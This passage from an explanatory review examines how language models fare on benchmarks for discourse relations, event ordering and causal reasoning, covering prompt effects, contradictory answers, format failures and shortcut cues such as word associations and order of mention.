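ChatGPT's causal and temporal abilities are also hard to compare because the questions took different forms. A typical causal question had two options written in everyday language, while a typical temporal question had four to six labels, including VAGUE and IS_INCLUDED. This may explain some of the difference in scores.

### Discourse relations with a connective

ChatGPT's F1 on the four top-level classes of explicit relations in the Penn Discourse Treebank was 34.9 with the plain prompt, 69.3 with the rewritten one and 84.7 with examples.

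The first of these scores is surprisingly low. On implicit relations, where there is no connective, the plain prompt scored 29.9, so showing ChatGPT words such as "but" and "because" seems to have gained it only about five points. (The two tests use different sentences, so the comparison is rough.)

One item suggests why. It uses "however" to join two claims about some music, that it has "an appropriate eeriness" as background and that it lacks resonance as a solo. Given the four classes, ChatGPT chose Contingency instead of the correct answer, Comparison. Given the eleven finer senses, it correctly chose Contrast, which is a type of Comparison. It could evidently connect "however" with a contrast, but not with the treebank's name for the larger category. "Contingency" and "Expansion" are technical terms in this dataset, and their meanings here only loosely match their everyday ones.

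The rewritten prompt removed much of this difficulty. It listed options such as "Comparison.Contrast, however" and "Contingency.Cause, so", which showed the class each sense belonged to and the kind of word that signaled it. For the item about the music, the correct option also contained the connective in the question, so a program could choose it by matching the words, without reading either argument. The rise from 34.9 to 69.3 therefore suggests that unfamiliar labels had caused many of the errors, but it does not show that ChatGPT had understood the sentences.

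### Discourse relations without a connective

ChatGPT improved much less on implicit relations, which have no connective to match. The table gives macro-F1 for the four classes and accuracy for the eleven senses of implicit relations in the Penn Discourse Treebank, and accuracy on DiscoGeM.

| Test | Random guessing | Plain prompt | Rewritten prompt | With examples | Trained system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
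| Four classes | 24.7 | 29.9 | 33.8 | 36.1 | 70.8 |
| Eleven senses | 9.1 | 15.6 | 20.3 | 24.5 | 64.6 |
| DiscoGeM, 18 labels | 5.6 | 10.8 | 20.8 | 2.0 to 3.7 | 48.7 |

On the four classes, ChatGPT's best macro-F1 was 11.4 points above random guessing and 34.7 below the trained system. Its accuracy in that setting was 44.2%, compared with 55% for always answering Expansion. On the eleven senses, its best accuracy was slightly below the 26% for always answering Cause. It did better against that baseline on macro-F1, where its score of 16.2 was about four times as high.

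Chan and colleagues found that ChatGPT did especially badly on Concession, Pragmatic Cause, Alternative and Synchrony. These four relations account for only 47 of the 1,039 test items but more than a third of the weight in the macro-F1 score. When ChatGPT could not classify a pair of sentences, it sometimes labelled the pair Cause.

The researchers suggest that ChatGPT may have failed to grasp both the abstract meaning of the labels and the relevant features of the text. If the labels had been the only obstacle, explaining them should have helped on implicit relations too, but the same kind of rewriting that added 34.4 points on explicit relations added only 3.9 on implicit ones. So part of the difficulty seems to be inferring the relation itself.

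However, for implicit relations, the rewritten prompt paired Concession with "if", a poor clue to a relation that denies an expectation. The version with examples used "nonetheless" instead.

Chan and colleagues also tried DiscoSense, a task that needs no label names. The model reads a sentence followed by a connective, then picks the most plausible of four endings. ChatGPT got 47% right with the rewritten prompt and 55% with examples, compared with 66% for the best trained system and 95% for people. One item describes a TV stand that took a while to assemble but had easy instructions, followed by "overall". The expected ending is that the TV stand is worth buying. With the rewritten prompt, ChatGPT chose an ending about a desk that took less than an hour to assemble, which doesn't fit the slow assembly or provide the summary that should follow "overall". A program selected wrong endings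 that were hard to rule out, so the test is harder than ordinary reading. But because the task uses no label names, unfamiliar terminology can't explain errors like this one.

### DiscoGeM and the effect of more examples

The rewritten DiscoGeM prompt added connectives and put most of the labels into plainer words. With it, accuracy rose from 10.8% to 20.8%, but macro-F1 rose only from 3.5 to 4.2, which means most of the correct answers came from a few labels. ChatGPT did best on novels, at 25.3%, and worst on Wikipedia, at 17.7%.

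ChatGPT did much worse when the prompt included solved examples. Its accuracy fell to 3.7% with one randomly chosen example, 3.3% with three, and 2.0% with 18, one for each label. That last score is about 26 of the 1,286 items, while picking labels at random would get about 71 right. A model that merely failed to understand the task should score near chance, so something in the longer prompts must have led ChatGPT to give wrong or unusable answers.

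Chan and colleagues point out that an implicit relation can have more than one meaning, which makes it hard to choose representative examples. This could explain why the examples did not help, but it is less clear why they would push the score below chance.

### Group conversations

The table gives micro-F1 scores on the two dialogue datasets, for the prompts that listed the relations without defining them.

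| Test | No examples | One example | Three examples | Best trained system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC, links only | 20.0 | 21.2 | 21.3 | 73.2 |
| STAC, links and relations | 4.4 | 6.2 | 7.4 | 55.7 |
| Molweni, links only | 28.3 | 27.2 | 26.5 | 78.1 |
| Molweni, links and relations | 5.4 | 6.8 | 6.9 | 54.8 |

Adding a definition of each relation to the prompt made little difference. With no examples, the score for links and relations on STAC fell from 4.4 to 4.3.

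ChatGPT scored low on links alone, so naming relations was not its only problem. When Chan and colleagues supplied the correct links, its accuracy at naming the relations rose to at most 25.9% on STAC and 23.0% on Molweni, about four times the score for random guessing. Its macro-F1 stayed below 14 on both.

In one printed STAC example, the prompt shows three messages, but ChatGPT returned ten links, most of them joining each message to the next and continuing as far as message 9. It labeled the link between "sorry raef-" and "at least i forgot to play it" as a question and its answer, though neither is a question. The printed prompt may be incomplete, because the correct answer also refers to a message that the prompt does not show. Even so, ChatGPT seems to have followed a template more than the content of the conversation.

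### Questions the study left open

Chan and colleagues used one rewritten prompt per task, so they could not tell how much a better prompt would have raised the scores. *Zero-shot Temporal Relation Extraction with ChatGPT* used yes-or-no questions and reported scores of 52.4 on MATRES, 37.0 on TimeBank-Dense and 24.3 on TDD-Man, all higher than Chan and colleagues' best results but still far below those of trained systems. Testing only one model also could not show whether larger models would have the same trouble. *GDLLM* (2025) later reported a MATRES score above 52.4 for OpenAI's GPT-4o without any training on the task.

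ChatGPT may have scored high on COPA because it had seen the questions before. COPA had been public for more than ten years, and Qiu and colleagues warn that OpenAI's models may have been trained on benchmark data. Chan and colleagues did not check for this. They also did not test whether ChatGPT would still pick the right cause when words that often occur together pointed to the wrong one.

Chan and colleagues asked ChatGPT about each pair of events once, in one direction, so their scores don't measure whether it would have answered consistently if asked the other way round. They also didn't delete the connectives from the explicit items or replace them with misleading ones, so it remained unclear whether ChatGPT had used the sentences at all or only the words that joined them.

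## Can models work out the order of events from a text?

The better models tested can usually identify whether one event came before or after another when a story presents events in order. They do worse on flashbacks and rarely detect that two events partly overlap, and many give contradictory answers when a question changes from "before" to "after".

Working out the order of events is hard partly because writers don't always tell them in order. Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, describe a story that mentions a job interview and, only much later, that the application made the shortlist in July. The reader has to place the shortlisting before the interview.

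The answers also have to be consistent with each other. If A came before B and B before C, then A came before C. A story with 17 events has 136 pairs, and misplacing one event can make up to 16 of them wrong. Because events last for some time, two of them can overlap, and neither "before" nor "after" describes that.

### Thirteen ways to line up two events

In 1983, the computer scientist James Allen listed the 13 possible relations between two stretches of time. The list has six relations, their reverses, and "equals", which is its own reverse. In the table, Y is a drive home from 5:00 to 5:30.

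| Relation of X to Y | Opposite | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| before | after | X ends, and Y starts after a gap | A meeting from 3:00 to 4:00 |
| meets | met by | X ends exactly when Y starts | A phone call from 4:50 to 5:00 |
| overlaps | overlapped by | X starts first and ends partway through Y | Rain from 4:00 to 5:10 |
| starts | started by | X and Y start together, and X ends first | A radio program from 5:00 to 5:15 |
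| during | contains | X starts after Y starts and ends before Y ends | A song from 5:05 to 5:09 |
| finishes | finished by | X starts later, and both end together | A traffic jam from 5:20 to 5:30 |
| equals | equals | X and Y start and end together | A podcast from 5:00 to 5:30 |

Stories rarely give clock times. A reader of "It was raining when Ana left work, but the sun was out by the time she got home" has to infer that the rain overlapped with Ana's trip home, starting before it and stopping during it.

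Two relations can together imply a third. If the rain overlaps the drive, and the drive meets the cooking that follows, then the rain came before the cooking. Other combinations allow several possibilities. If A overlaps B and B overlaps C, then A may come before C, meet it or overlap it.

Most older benchmarks don't test this level of detail. MATRES records only which event started first, so it would label the rain and the drive BEFORE, as it would two events a month apart.

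### Contradictory answers

In April 2023, ChatGPT scored far below trained systems on the standard news datasets and contradicted itself. For *Zero-shot Temporal Relation Extraction with ChatGPT*, the researchers asked it whether one event happened before another. When it replied that the text did not make this clear, they asked about the other possible relations. In 84% of these cases ChatGPT then chose a definite relation, and 96% of those choices were wrong.

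One of the researchers' texts is an obituary of George Lowe, who helped Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay reach the summit of Everest in 1953. When they asked ChatGPT whether Lowe died after he helped the climbers, it replied "Not specified". When they asked whether he died before he helped them, it replied "Yes".

Qiu and colleagues measured this kind of contradiction with 224 pairs of "before" and "after" questions about news articles. Exactly one answer in each pair should be yes. A model guessing at random would get both right a quarter of the time and give the same answer to both half the time.

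Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4 answered both questions correctly for 64.3% of the pairs and contradicted itself by giving the same answer to both for 31.3%. It was wrong but consistent on only about 4.5%, so most of its failures were contradictions. An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, contradicted itself on 69.6% of pairs, and LLaMA-2-7B did so almost every time. Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered GPT-4's contradiction rate to 27.2%, and also asking it to reason step by step helped only slightly.

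Later models did better on the same questions. Kim and Hwang (2025), in *Counterfactual-Consistency Prompting for Relative Temporal Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested four of them with three worked examples in every prompt, so these are not zero-shot results. They also tried a method in which the model writes the opposite question, changing "before" to "after", answers it, and then answers the original question using both the opposite question and its answer. The table gives the results as percentages. Accuracy here counts each question separately, so it is not comparable with GPT-4's 64.3%.

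| Model | Accuracy, plain prompt | Inconsistent, plain prompt | Accuracy, with opposite question | Inconsistent, with opposite question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 65.4 | 57.6 | 75.9 | 32.7 |
| Llama-3 70B | 76.6 | 39.7 | 87.3 | 19.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.8 | 36.6 | 88.8 | 19.6 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 20.1 | 93.8 | 8.0 |

The method more than halved GPT-4o's inconsistency without giving it new facts about the article. GPT-4o could therefore often work out the right order but didn't when given only one version of the question.

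The models were worse at ordering events that a story only implies. On TRACIE, which tests this with short stories, GPT-4o's inconsistency rate was 27.0% with the plain prompt, 32.4% when it reasoned step by step and 17.6% with the opposite question. For this dataset, Kim and Hwang counted a group of similar questions as inconsistent if any answer in it was wrong, so these rates include ordinary mistakes.

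Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Temporal Token Matters* that changing "before" to "after" in a simple question can still lead models to give inconsistent answers.

Contradictions can also involve three or more events, as when a model puts A before B, B before C and C before A. *Beyond Pairwise* (2025) compared two ways of getting a full timeline from GPT-4o. Asking about one pair of events at a time produced an average of 29 such contradictions per document, while asking for the whole timeline at once produced 7 to 10. The single request also took about one minute instead of seven.

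### Order of mention and tense

Order of mention is one of several surface cues that let a model guess the order of two events. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?*, looked for examples in which such a guess would be wrong. They measured how strongly a feature P points to a relation r by counting how often the two occur together in the training data:

b(P, r) = c(P, r) / Σ c(P, r′)

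Here c is a count, and the sum runs over all the relations considered. If 70 of the 100 pairs with a feature are labelled BEFORE, the feature's score for BEFORE is 0.7. Fang and colleagues then selected test items whose correct answer was clearly less common among pairs with that feature than in the dataset as a whole.

The order in which a text mentions events can be misleading. A MATRES article says that events are now "doing the work for Schumer", a candidate for office, and then mentions a topic "raised in Saturday night's debate", even though the debate came first.

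Tense can also mislead. In another article, Madeleine Albright "told" something to ambassadors who had come to "offer condolences". She spoke after they offered condolences, but only 27% of pairs with the same verb forms have that order.

The events themselves also suggest an order, since people usually see a doctor after they get sick. But in "I went to see the doctor. However, I was more seriously sick", the visit comes first.

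Fang and colleagues found that both trained and prompted models scored lower on these items. This would be expected if the models relied on such features, but it isn't conclusive, because passages that go against the usual pattern may be harder to understand anyway.

To test whether models prefer chronological order, Qiu and colleagues wrote two versions of 100 short event sequences, one in chronological order and one not, and compared the probabilities the models assigned to them. The models slightly preferred chronological order, but the two versions did not always mean the same thing. For example, one pair was "Mary was very stressed about the job, but she got it" and "Mary got the job. She was very stressed about it." Most people would take the second to mean that the stress came after the job offer. When the sentences contained "before" or "after", the models had almost no preference.

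### Finished and unfinished events

Whether two events overlap can depend on the form of a verb. "Rob washed the dishes" describes the washing as complete, while "Rob was washing the dishes" describes it as in progress, so it may still be going on when the next event happens. Linguists call this difference grammatical aspect.

*How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models notice it, using 16 short stories from earlier experiments with people. Each story had two versions that differed only in the form of one verb. In one story, Lena either "ran" or "was running" down the stairs, and the model had to judge whether the phrase "Lena downstairs" or "Lena not downstairs" was true. The paper tests GPT-4o and a smaller and a larger version each of Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2, with 30 variants of each prompt. The table averages the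 results over all the stories.

| Verb form | Phrase to judge | Expected answer | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ran | Lena downstairs | True | 88% | 88% |
| ran | Lena not downstairs | False | 89% | 93% |
| was running | Lena downstairs | False | 35% | 61% |
| was running | Lena not downstairs | True | 18% | 71% |

The models mostly treated unfinished events as finished. The expected answers are open to dispute, because "was running down the stairs" doesn't establish whether Lena reached the bottom. A careful reader might choose the "Can't Decide" option, but the models chose that or "Both" in only 9% of their responses, so caution does not explain the low scores.

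### A complete timeline for 360 stories

In October 2026, Sakhawat and colleagues tested whether models could label every pair of events in a story with one of Allen's 13 relations. They wrote 360 English passages, mostly personal stories set in Bangladesh, and labeled all the pairs themselves. Each passage had 8 to 78 events, with a median of 17. Only 22 passages gave a year or a day of the month, so models had to place most events relative to one another. In about 24% of the before/after pairs, the text mentioned the later event first.

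Each model received a passage, a numbered list of its events and a one-line definition of each relation. It had to return a grid with a row and a column for every event, and a symbol in each cell for the relation between the row's event and the column's event. The grid covered each pair twice, once in each direction, so the researchers could check whether the two answers agreed. They scored only one of the two answers and counted a missing answer as wrong.

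The models were mostly small and cheap, and the whole run cost $8.84. All except Mistral-Nemo had a setting for how much to reason before answering, and the researchers set it to medium.

| System | Macro-F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.270 | 0.452 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 0.215 | 0.350 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 0.128 | 0.328 |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 0.119 | 0.202 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.003 | 0.001 |
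| Always "before" | 0.058 | 0.607 |
| Order of mention | 0.072 | 0.601 |

The last two rows are baselines. No model matched their accuracy, but every model except Mistral-Nemo beat both of them on macro-F1.

These scores combine three kinds of failure. A model may write an answer that the scoring program can't read, treat the order in which the text mentions events as the order in which they happened, or have the timeline wrong.

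### Format failures

DeepSeek gave no usable answer for 40% of pairs, mainly because the scoring program discarded any row with the wrong number of symbols. The program could not match the symbols in such a row to columns. This happened to 18% of DeepSeek's rows, and more than three quarters of those were off by exactly one symbol.

DeepSeek was least likely to give usable answers for long passages. The 33 passages with more than 40 events contain 39.5% of all the pairs, and it gave usable answers for only a third of those. For passages with 8 to 15 events, it gave usable answers for at least 96.8% of the pairs.

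Sakhawat and colleagues set the strict rule before running any model. Afterward they wrote a more tolerant program, called a recovery parser, which keeps any answer that doesn't depend on where the extra or missing symbol is. Suppose a row should have five answers, but the model wrote six: before, before, before, before, after, after. Columns 1, 2, 3 and 5 get the same answers whether the first or the last symbol is dropped, so the program keeps those and leaves column 4 blank. It then fills the gaps it can, using the model's answer for the same pair in the other direction.

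The table shows what happened to every 100 pairs under each rule, worked out from the published accuracy and coverage.

| Model | Strict: right | Strict: wrong | Strict: no usable answer | Tolerant: right | Tolerant: wrong | Tolerant: no usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 45 | 15 | 40 | 63 | 21 | 16 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 35 | 13 | 52 | 58 | 29 | 13 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 33 | 25 | 42 | 54 | 44 | 2 |
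| Qwen3.7-Flash | 20 | 14 | 66 | 36 | 28 | 36 |

With the tolerant program, DeepSeek was about as accurate as always answering "before". Most of its gap to that baseline therefore came from miscounted symbols, which have little to do with understanding a story. But its macro-F1 rose only from 0.270 to 0.301, so these format errors explain little of its trouble with the rarer relations.

ChatGPT had a similar problem in 2023. When researchers asked it to list every event that happened before a given one in TDD-Man's long articles, it often returned text in no usable format, sometimes random words from the article, and its F1 was 0.5 out of 100.

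### Flashbacks

Sakhawat and colleagues examined how far the models relied on order of mention, using the before/after pairs that each model had answered. They separated the order in which the passage mentions the events from their order in the prompt's numbered list.

DeepSeek was right about 91% to 92% of the time when the passage, the list or both gave the events in their true order. When both were reversed, as in most flashbacks, DeepSeek was right 74% of the time and GPT-6-Luna 71%. Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite seems to have relied on the list, since its accuracy was 38% when only the list was reversed and 23% when the passage was too.

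The passage and the list both gave the events in reverse order for 18% of the before/after pairs that DeepSeek answered. By a rough calculation, these pairs account for about 40% of its before/after errors. Most of the other errors were on pairs where both gave the events in the order they happened, so order of mention can't explain them.

Flashbacks are also difficult for models that process video. In *NEST* (2026), a benchmark of long-video understanding, five of seven models scored an F1 of 0 on relations that involve flashbacks. The best, Qwen2.5-VL 32B, scored 28.6 out of 100.

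### Wrong timelines

Even when the strict program could read DeepSeek's answers, a quarter of them were wrong. The 22,665 pairs that four of the models all answered allow a fair comparison. DeepSeek got 80.5% of these right and GPT-6-Luna 78.6%, compared with 61.5% for always answering "before". Both models clearly got some information about order from the text, but these pairs are easier than average because they come mostly from short passages.

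The models did worst on overlaps. On all pairs, DeepSeek's F1 was 0.65 for "before", 0.56 for "after" and about 0.4 for "during" and "contains". No model scored above 0.07 on "overlaps" or "overlapped by", though these make up only 2.5% of the pairs, so the estimates are rough. DeepSeek labeled 24% of the true overlaps "before", which gets the starting order right but misses that the first event was still going on when the second began.

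A model can be consistent about the order of events and still make many mistakes. DeepSeek got a quarter of its answers wrong, although its labels rarely contradicted each other. Among the pairs that it labeled in both directions, the two labels disagreed for only 0.3%, compared with 37.6% for Qwen3.7-Flash. Of the grids in which DeepSeek labeled every pair, 88% described a possible timeline.

The researchers then used a program to turn each grid into a possible timeline with the fewest changes it could find. DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 0.452 to 0.591, but almost all the gain came from filling in missing answers. Filling every gap with "before", without any logic, raised accuracy to 0.702.

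This differs from GPT-4's results in 2023, when nearly all the failures were contradictions. But GPT-4 answered each question separately, while DeepSeek wrote both directions into one grid and could have derived one from the other.

Sakhawat and colleagues conclude that models mostly misread the relations in a text and seldom fail to combine them. If DeepSeek often failed to combine relations it had read correctly, many of its errors would be on pairs of events whose relation follows from two others it got right. Among pairs at least two sentences apart, this was true of only 4.4% of the pairs it got wrong, compared with 78.1% of the pairs it got right.

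Some of the models' apparent errors may be annotation errors. In 32 of the 360 passages, the gold labels contradict each other, with A meeting B, B meeting C and A also meeting C. This is impossible, because A ends when B starts and C starts only when B ends. Without those passages, DeepSeek's macro-F1 is 0.290. On 665 pairs, at least four models agreed on a label that differed from the gold label, and nobody has checked which was right.

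We also don't know how well people would do, because the researchers did not measure agreement between annotators. They report that earlier work by Sun, Tong and colleagues (2025) found that people and most models were less accurate at ordering events in biographies when relative expressions replaced the dates. Their own study used a single prompt and ran each model once.

### Stronger models

The strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better. In Kim and Hwang's tests, the larger model of each family was more accurate and more consistent than the smaller one. But few studies report scores for top models on complete timelines. Sakhawat and colleagues draw no conclusions about scale because developers have not published the sizes of all five models.

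Training on labeled examples can make up for a model's small size. *GDLLM* reports a micro-F1 of 90.9 on MATRES for a system trained this way and built on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model by current standards. MATRES ignores when events end, so the score is weak evidence of how well the system detects overlapping events in a story.

A stronger model, Gemini-3-Pro-Preview, correctly ordered four undated pieces of testimony from one character in *MemGround* (2026), which tests long-term memory through games. It explained that the character's attitude had changed from dismissive to worried, and it also seems to have used a doorbell mentioned in two of the pieces. This is a single case and not a score, but it shows a model using a story's content to order undated events.

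## Do high scores on causal benchmarks show causal understanding?

High scores show that a model knows a lot about what usually causes what. They are weaker evidence that it can tell from a text whether one event caused another. *Is ChatGPT a Good Causal Reasoner?* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4 scored 98.1% on COPA when choosing between two options, but 68.2% when judging each option separately. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3 Opus scored 99.1% on COPA but 69.2% on hard questions about news from 2024.

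### Four ways to get a right answer

In one COPA question, a man broke his toe, and the model must choose whether the cause was a hole in his sock or a hammer he dropped on his foot. A model could pick the hammer because it has learned that heavy objects break bones, because it associates words like "hammer", "foot" and "broke", or because its training data included this question and its answer.

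The remaining possibility is that the model works out the cause from the text. COPA can't really test this, because each question has only one sentence about what happened. A proper test needs a story that shows what the cause was. Suppose the man kicked a door, felt his toe break, and only then dropped the hammer on his foot. A reader who went by what usually breaks toes would still blame the hammer, even though the story shows that kicking the door broke his toe.

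### Word cues in COPA

Kavumba and colleagues (2019), in *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, trained RoBERTa on only the two answer options for each COPA question, without the sentence the question asks about. It still got 59.6% of the test questions right, compared with 50% for guessing.

They traced this to certain words appearing more often in correct options or in wrong ones. In 55 of the 500 training questions, only one of the two options contained "was", and that option was correct 61.8% of the time. When only one option contained "the", that option was correct 38.8% of the time.

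To remove these cues, the researchers wrote a mirrored version of every training question, with the same two options but the opposite answer. In one original question, a stain came out of a shirt, and the possible causes are that someone bleached the shirt or patched it. In the mirrored version, the shirt no longer has a hole, so patching is the right answer. Each option is now correct once and wrong once, so you can't tell from its words alone whether it is right. People got 97% of a sample of the mirrored questions right, compared with 100% of the originals.

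Kavumba and colleagues then trained RoBERTa and BERT, an older model, on either the original set or this larger set, called Balanced COPA, and tested them on the original test questions. The table splits the 500 test questions into the 190 that RoBERTa could reliably answer from the options alone and the other 310.

| Model and training set | All questions | Answerable from options alone | Other questions |
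|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, original | 76.5% | 83.9% | 71.9% |
| BERT, balanced | 74.5% | 74.7% | 74.4% |
| RoBERTa, original | 87.7% | 91.6% | 85.3% |
| RoBERTa, balanced | 89.0% | 88.9% | 89.0% |

When trained on the original set, BERT scored 12 points higher on questions with cues than on those without. Training on the balanced set removed this gap but barely changed overall accuracy. BERT had evidently used the cues in the original set and learned something more useful from the balanced one.

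These cues explain little of chat models' high scores. A zero-shot model has less chance to learn them, and a cue that raises accuracy from 50% to 60% can't account for a score of 98%.

Associations between the question and the options could matter more. Before BERT, the best programs for COPA measured how often words from the question and the options appeared together in a large body of text. Kavumba and colleagues list a score of 71.4% for one of them. In *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?* (2022), RoBERTa averaged 78% after the researchers had shuffled the words within each option. This shows that a model can do well without the word order, but not that it lacks causal knowledge, since most people would also pick the right option if it read "foot his on hammer a dropped he".

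### Questions newer than the models

Chi and colleagues suspected that models do well on older benchmarks partly because the material was in their training data. They built CausalProbe-2024 from BBC and *Guardian* articles published between January 1 and April 29, 2024. The training data of the four models they tested ended in August 2023 or earlier.

GPT-3.5 wrote the questions. For the hard set, it summarized an article, listed cause-effect pairs from the summary, and made up false pairs as wrong options. Each question comes with a short background passage, which COPA and e-CARE don't provide. The table gives accuracy without any special prompting method.

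| Model | COPA | e-CARE | CausalProbe easy | CausalProbe hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 99.1% | 86.1% | 75.8% | 69.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 94.8% | 81.4% | 73.2% | 67.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 93.7% | 77.8% | 71.5% | 65.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2% | 68.4% | 61.6% | 56.5% |

Chi and colleagues conclude that the models mostly retrieve causal knowledge from their training, which they call level-1 reasoning. They argue that current models can't do level-2 reasoning, which means deriving causal knowledge that is new to the model.

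The drop in scores is large, but the new questions differ from the old ones in more than their date. They are about news events, and the wrong options in the hard set are deliberately misleading. GPT-3.5 also got only 67.1% on the hard questions it had generated, so either its answers were often inconsistent or some of the answers marked correct are wrong. Isolating the effect of novelty would require questions written in the same way from old articles.

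In one of the researchers' own results, scores rose considerably when the background passage was included, which suggests that the models used information from the text as well as what they already knew.

Chi and colleagues also tested directly for memorization by measuring how unexpected the least predictable tenth of the words in each benchmark was to the two Llama models. For Llama 3 8B, the average was 16.64 on COPA, 9.03 on the easy new questions and 9.70 on the hard ones. The researchers treat a lower number as a sign of fresher text. But memorized text should be less surprising to a model, so the lower numbers on the new questions seem to suggest memorization instead, though they may be lower only because GPT-3.5 writes predictable prose. The publication dates are better evidence that the questions were new.

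### Finding causes where there are none

COPA's questions presuppose that a causal relationship exists. Gao and colleagues removed this hint by splitting each question into two yes-or-no questions, one for each option. They tested four OpenAI models in March and April 2023.

| Model | Choosing between two options | Accepting the right option | Rejecting the wrong option |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 94.4% | 55.6% | 92.4% |
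| text-davinci-003 | 93.2% | 80.4% | 82.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 96.3% | 96.3% | 43.2% |
| GPT-4 | 98.1% | 97.9% | 38.5% |

GPT-4 classified more than 60% of the wrong options as causal, whereas the oldest model often rejected real causes.

Some of GPT-4's "errors" are defensible, because the wrong option in a COPA question only has to be less plausible than the correct one, not impossible. In one question, a woman hums to herself, and the correct cause is that she was in a good mood, while the wrong one is that she was nervous. Nervous people do hum, so answering yes to both would be reasonable.

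GPT-4 made the same mistake with news articles, where this excuse is weaker. In EventStoryLine, a collection of news stories, annotators marked which events cause which. One sentence describes a woman who was suspended from her job at a Kraft Foods plant, came back with a gun, killed two people and injured a third. Asked whether "suspended" and "injuring" are causally related, a model should answer yes. GPT-4 found 94.7% of the causal pairs, but only 27.2% of the pairs it called causal were marked as causal. Its F1 was 42.2, compared with 67.9 for the best trained system.

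Gao and colleagues suggest that this is because people often write that one event led to another but rarely that two events were unrelated, so a model sees few examples of the latter.

They also suspected that training on human feedback makes models report causes too readily, because OpenAI's later models were more likely to report them. They couldn't test this on OpenAI's models, so they trained FLAN-T5-Large, a small open model, on a public set of human preferences. Its accuracy on the unrelated pairs in EventStoryLine fell from 18.6% to 1.5%. This fits their suspicion, but the model already called most unrelated pairs causal before this training.

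Examples in the prompt usually hurt performance. With one causal and two unrelated pairs as examples, GPT-3.5's accuracy on unrelated pairs in EventStoryLine fell from 54.4% to 26.6%. ChatGPT's accuracy on HeadlineCause had dropped similarly.

More recent results are better. Chi and colleagues also wrote questions with one to four correct answers. Claude 3 Opus chose no wrong options on about 85% of them, though it often missed some of the right ones. In *A Multi-Level Benchmark for Causal Language Understanding in Social Media Discourse* (2025), Ding, Ping and colleagues had GPT-4o label 8,800 Reddit posts about public health. Human checkers agreed with 90.2% of its decisions on whether a post contained a causal claim, while a program that always answered "no" would have been right about 65% of the time. The checkers could see the model's answer before judging it, which may have made them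 more likely to agree.

### Thirteen open models on twelve datasets

*Benchmarking LLMs for Pairwise Causal Discovery in Biomedical and Multi-Domain Contexts* (Anuyah, Shajee-Mohan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 open models on two tasks. In detection, the model labels a text as containing a causal relationship or not. In extraction, it copies out the phrases that state the cause and the effect. The texts came from 12 datasets, and the prompts ranged from bare instructions to worked examples with reasoning.

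DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B had the best detection score, 49.6%, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B had the best extraction score, 47.1%. The human annotators identified 95% of the causal texts.

The detection test separates causal language from real causes. In "The patient has an infection. His temperature rose", readers infer that the infection caused the rise, although the text has no causal word. "The cause of the rash is unknown" has a causal word but doesn't identify a cause. The table gives the best model's detection scores.

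| Type of text | One sentence | Several sentences |
|---|---|---|
| With causal words | 47.7% | 50.6% |
| Without causal words | 66.0% | 34.0% |

Anuyah and colleagues write that the models did best on single sentences with an explicit causal word, but in their table, 12 of the 13 models scored higher on detection for single sentences without one. This is probably because the non-causal examples in the set with causal words contained such words too, so a model that relied on the word alone would go wrong. When the cause and effect were in different sentences, the models did worse without causal words.

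The scores probably understate what the models understood. Llama 3.3 70B got only 15.6% on detection, a task with two possible answers, which suggests that many of its replies were unusable. The DeepSeek models often ran out of space while reasoning and never gave an answer. The benchmark also counts reported claims, such as "Scientists believe X causes Y", as non-causal, and someone who didn't know this rule could easily disagree. None of the 13 models has more than 70 billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence about the strongest systems of 2026.

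### Taking order for cause

One way to rule out stored knowledge is to use invented events. In *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 models on sentences about events named "event1", "event2" and so on. A typical sentence said that one event preceded another, and none said what caused what.

The researchers then had the model choose between "X caused Y", "Y caused X" and neither. They based its choice on the probability it assigned to the last event number in statements such as "event1 causes event2". X happened first in every case, and the table shows how often the 7B model chose "X caused Y".

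| Training sentences | Test phrased as "X causes Y" | Test phrased as "Y is caused by X" |
|---|---|---|
| "X preceded Y" | 92.6% | 1.9% |
| "Y followed X" | 0% | 100% |

The two kinds of training sentence describe the same facts but led to opposite answers. The model had learned the order in which event numbers tend to appear and did not use the sentence's meaning. The 13B and 70B models did the same.

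Reversing the order of mention in just 10% of the training sentences made the models rely on it much less. But models of all three sizes then tended to conclude that X had caused Y simply because X happened first, and the larger models did this more often. This is the *post hoc* fallacy, which people commit too.

The 7B model learned something correct about time and cause, since it ruled out the later event as a cause of the earlier one in 76.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. But it did no better than guessing when the training sentences said that Y would not have happened without X, which nearly states that X caused Y.

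The experiment shows how models may pick up causal beliefs during training, but it doesn't show how they read a story in a prompt. Joshi and colleagues chose this setup because they were interested in models that learn from large collections of documents. They also found that training can correct the *post hoc* fallacy. When the training data included some explicit statements about which events did and didn't cause others, the model was more likely to choose "neither" for pairs with no such statement.

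### Similar questions with opposite answers

*CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) contains pairs of questions that share almost all their words but have opposite answers. For example, umbrella sales and traffic jams both go up in monsoon season. The answer to "Will the increase of umbrella sales cause traffic jams during monsoon season?" is no, while the answer to "Will monsoon season cause the increase of umbrella sales and traffic jams?" is yes.

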